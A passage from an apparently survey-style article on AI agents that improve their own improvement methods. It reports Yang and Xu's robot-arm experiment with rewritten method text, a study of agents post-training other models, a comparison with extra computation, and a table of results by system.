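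These layers are not quite the same as levels, because a new layer helps to solve the task but doesn't improve the operation that writes layers. The results suggest that a deeper stack can be useful, but the system stops adding layers when another one no longer raises the score on its validation tasks. Its gains therefore stop at some depth, much as they did after five or six levels in Chandra and colleagues' towers of optimisers. Envisioning gives no scores for individual layers, so it is unclear how quickly the gains shrank.

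### A robot agent that rewrote its method

*Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (Yang and Xu, 2026) directly tested whether an agent could improve how it improves. A language model, guided by a list of rules and facts, controlled a simulated robot arm. After each batch of tasks, an improver analyzed the failures and rewrote the list. The system kept the new version only if it passed at least three more validation trials than the old one and was no less safe. The improver followed written advice called the method text. At level 3, another part of the system could rewrite the method text.

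Level 2 worked well. With the starting list, the agent passed 42 of 99 trials on kinds of task that the improver had never seen. Five runs that kept new lists raised this to between 60 and 84. Most of the gain came from the first one or two accepted changes, and later candidates were no better. The agent could make only 14 requests to the language model per task, and it had mainly learned to give the robot more instructions per request. This did not help a different language model, whose passes fell from 21 to 13 with one of the learned lists.

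The first attempt at level 3 failed. Rule lists produced with the original method passed 117 of 144 trials, and those from three rewritten methods passed 110 to 112. The method text is supposed to explain how to find good rules, but the rewrites had filled it with advice that belongs in the rule list, such as how high this particular robot should hold its gripper.

Yang and Xu then added a check that rejected any method naming this robot's parts, tools or movements. In the second attempt, the system adopted one of three rewrites after it beat the original by 112 trials to 83. But the original, with almost the same wording, had scored 117 in the first attempt, so the rewrite may have won because the original had an unlucky run.

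To check, Yang and Xu ran each method three more times from the same starting list. The table shows passes out of 99 on one set of unfamiliar tasks.

| Method | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| original | 42 | 82 | 42 |
| rewritten | 79 | 84 | 66 |

The rewritten method did better overall, with three scores totaling 229 passes against 166 for the other method's three. But if the choice of method made no difference, any three of the six scores were equally likely to be the rewritten method's. Of the 20 ways to choose three scores from six, three give a total of at least 229, so the probability of doing this well by chance is 3/20, or 0.15. On a second set of tasks, it was 0.10.

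The best run with the original method was nearly as good as the best with the new one. If the new method helps, it probably does so by making failed runs rarer, since two of the original method's three runs kept no changes. The new method also failed a safety test that Yang and Xu had set in advance, because two of its trials ended with the robot touching the table.

Like AIDE²'s swap test, this one had too few runs to rule out a useful difference between improvers.

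### New strategies and extra computation

An agent that can change its whole approach may still not do so. Turing Post describes a study, *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*, in which agents trained other language models. Across 1,338 attempts, the agents raised the average benchmark score from 10.4% to 23.0%, but they tested a different training strategy in only about 2% of cases. Otherwise, they made small adjustments to their first plan.

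Giving the agents memory, skills and feedback raised the average on one coding test from 41.4% to 62.8%, but they still rarely changed strategy. Human guidance changed their first choice of plan, but they then went back to small adjustments. Using two to eight times as much computation helped with easier tasks but made almost no difference to the hardest. These results support Hanson's point that an agent can have the power to change a higher level without being able to change it well.

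A much simpler alternative to evolving a harness is to use more computation on each answer. Suppose an agent solves a task 30% of the time and a program can check its answers. In four independent attempts, it will succeed at least once 76% of the time (1 − 0.7⁴), even though the agent itself has not improved. *Dalek* cites a comparison in which automatic harness evolution did not consistently beat this kind of extra computation when both had the same feedback and computing budget. The evolved harnesses also generalised poorly to new tasks.

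In Yang and Xu's experiment, the learned lists improved results more than a moderate amount of extra computation did. With the starting list, raising the limit from 14 requests to 20 increased the agent's passes from 42 trials to 68. With each of three learned lists, the agent passed 77 to 84 trials using at most 14 requests. Raising the limit to 20 increased that to 83 to 89, but roughly halved the learned lists' lead over the starting list. In an earlier pilot with no limit, the agent solved 47 of 51 tasks with the starting list, which left little to improve. The comparison between learned lists and extra requests doesn't count the computation used to find the lists.

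### Results by system

The next table gives the gain from the highest level each system changed, as far as researchers have measured it separately. "3+" means that the improver can edit itself, so one program covers level 3 and all levels above it.

| System | Highest level changed | Gain from that level | Change by round | Strength of test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STOP | 3+ | positive with GPT-4, negative with weaker models | performance rose or fell, depending on the model | same starting point; mixed results |
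| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 3, through better coding | 0.0 on mathematics grading | – | five runs; improver and task agent moved together |
| Hyperagents | 3+ | 0.620 on mathematics grading, against 0.0 | early advantage almost gone by round 200 | swap test with five runs; format errors inflate the gain |
| MetaRSI | 4 | 2.3 points in round 2 | gains fell, with q about 0.58 | swap test in one round; average of five runs |
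| Skill^∞ | 3+ | 4.8 points | – | close to a swap test; average of five runs |
| Meta^n | added layers, fixed improver | – | layers stop when validation scores stop rising | tests with parts removed |
| Yang and Xu's robot agent | 3 | 63 and 76 more passes out of 297 | one of six rewrites adopted | swap test with three runs each; inconclusive |
| AIDE² | 3, in the swap test only | −0.002 | – | swap test with three runs each; inconclusive |
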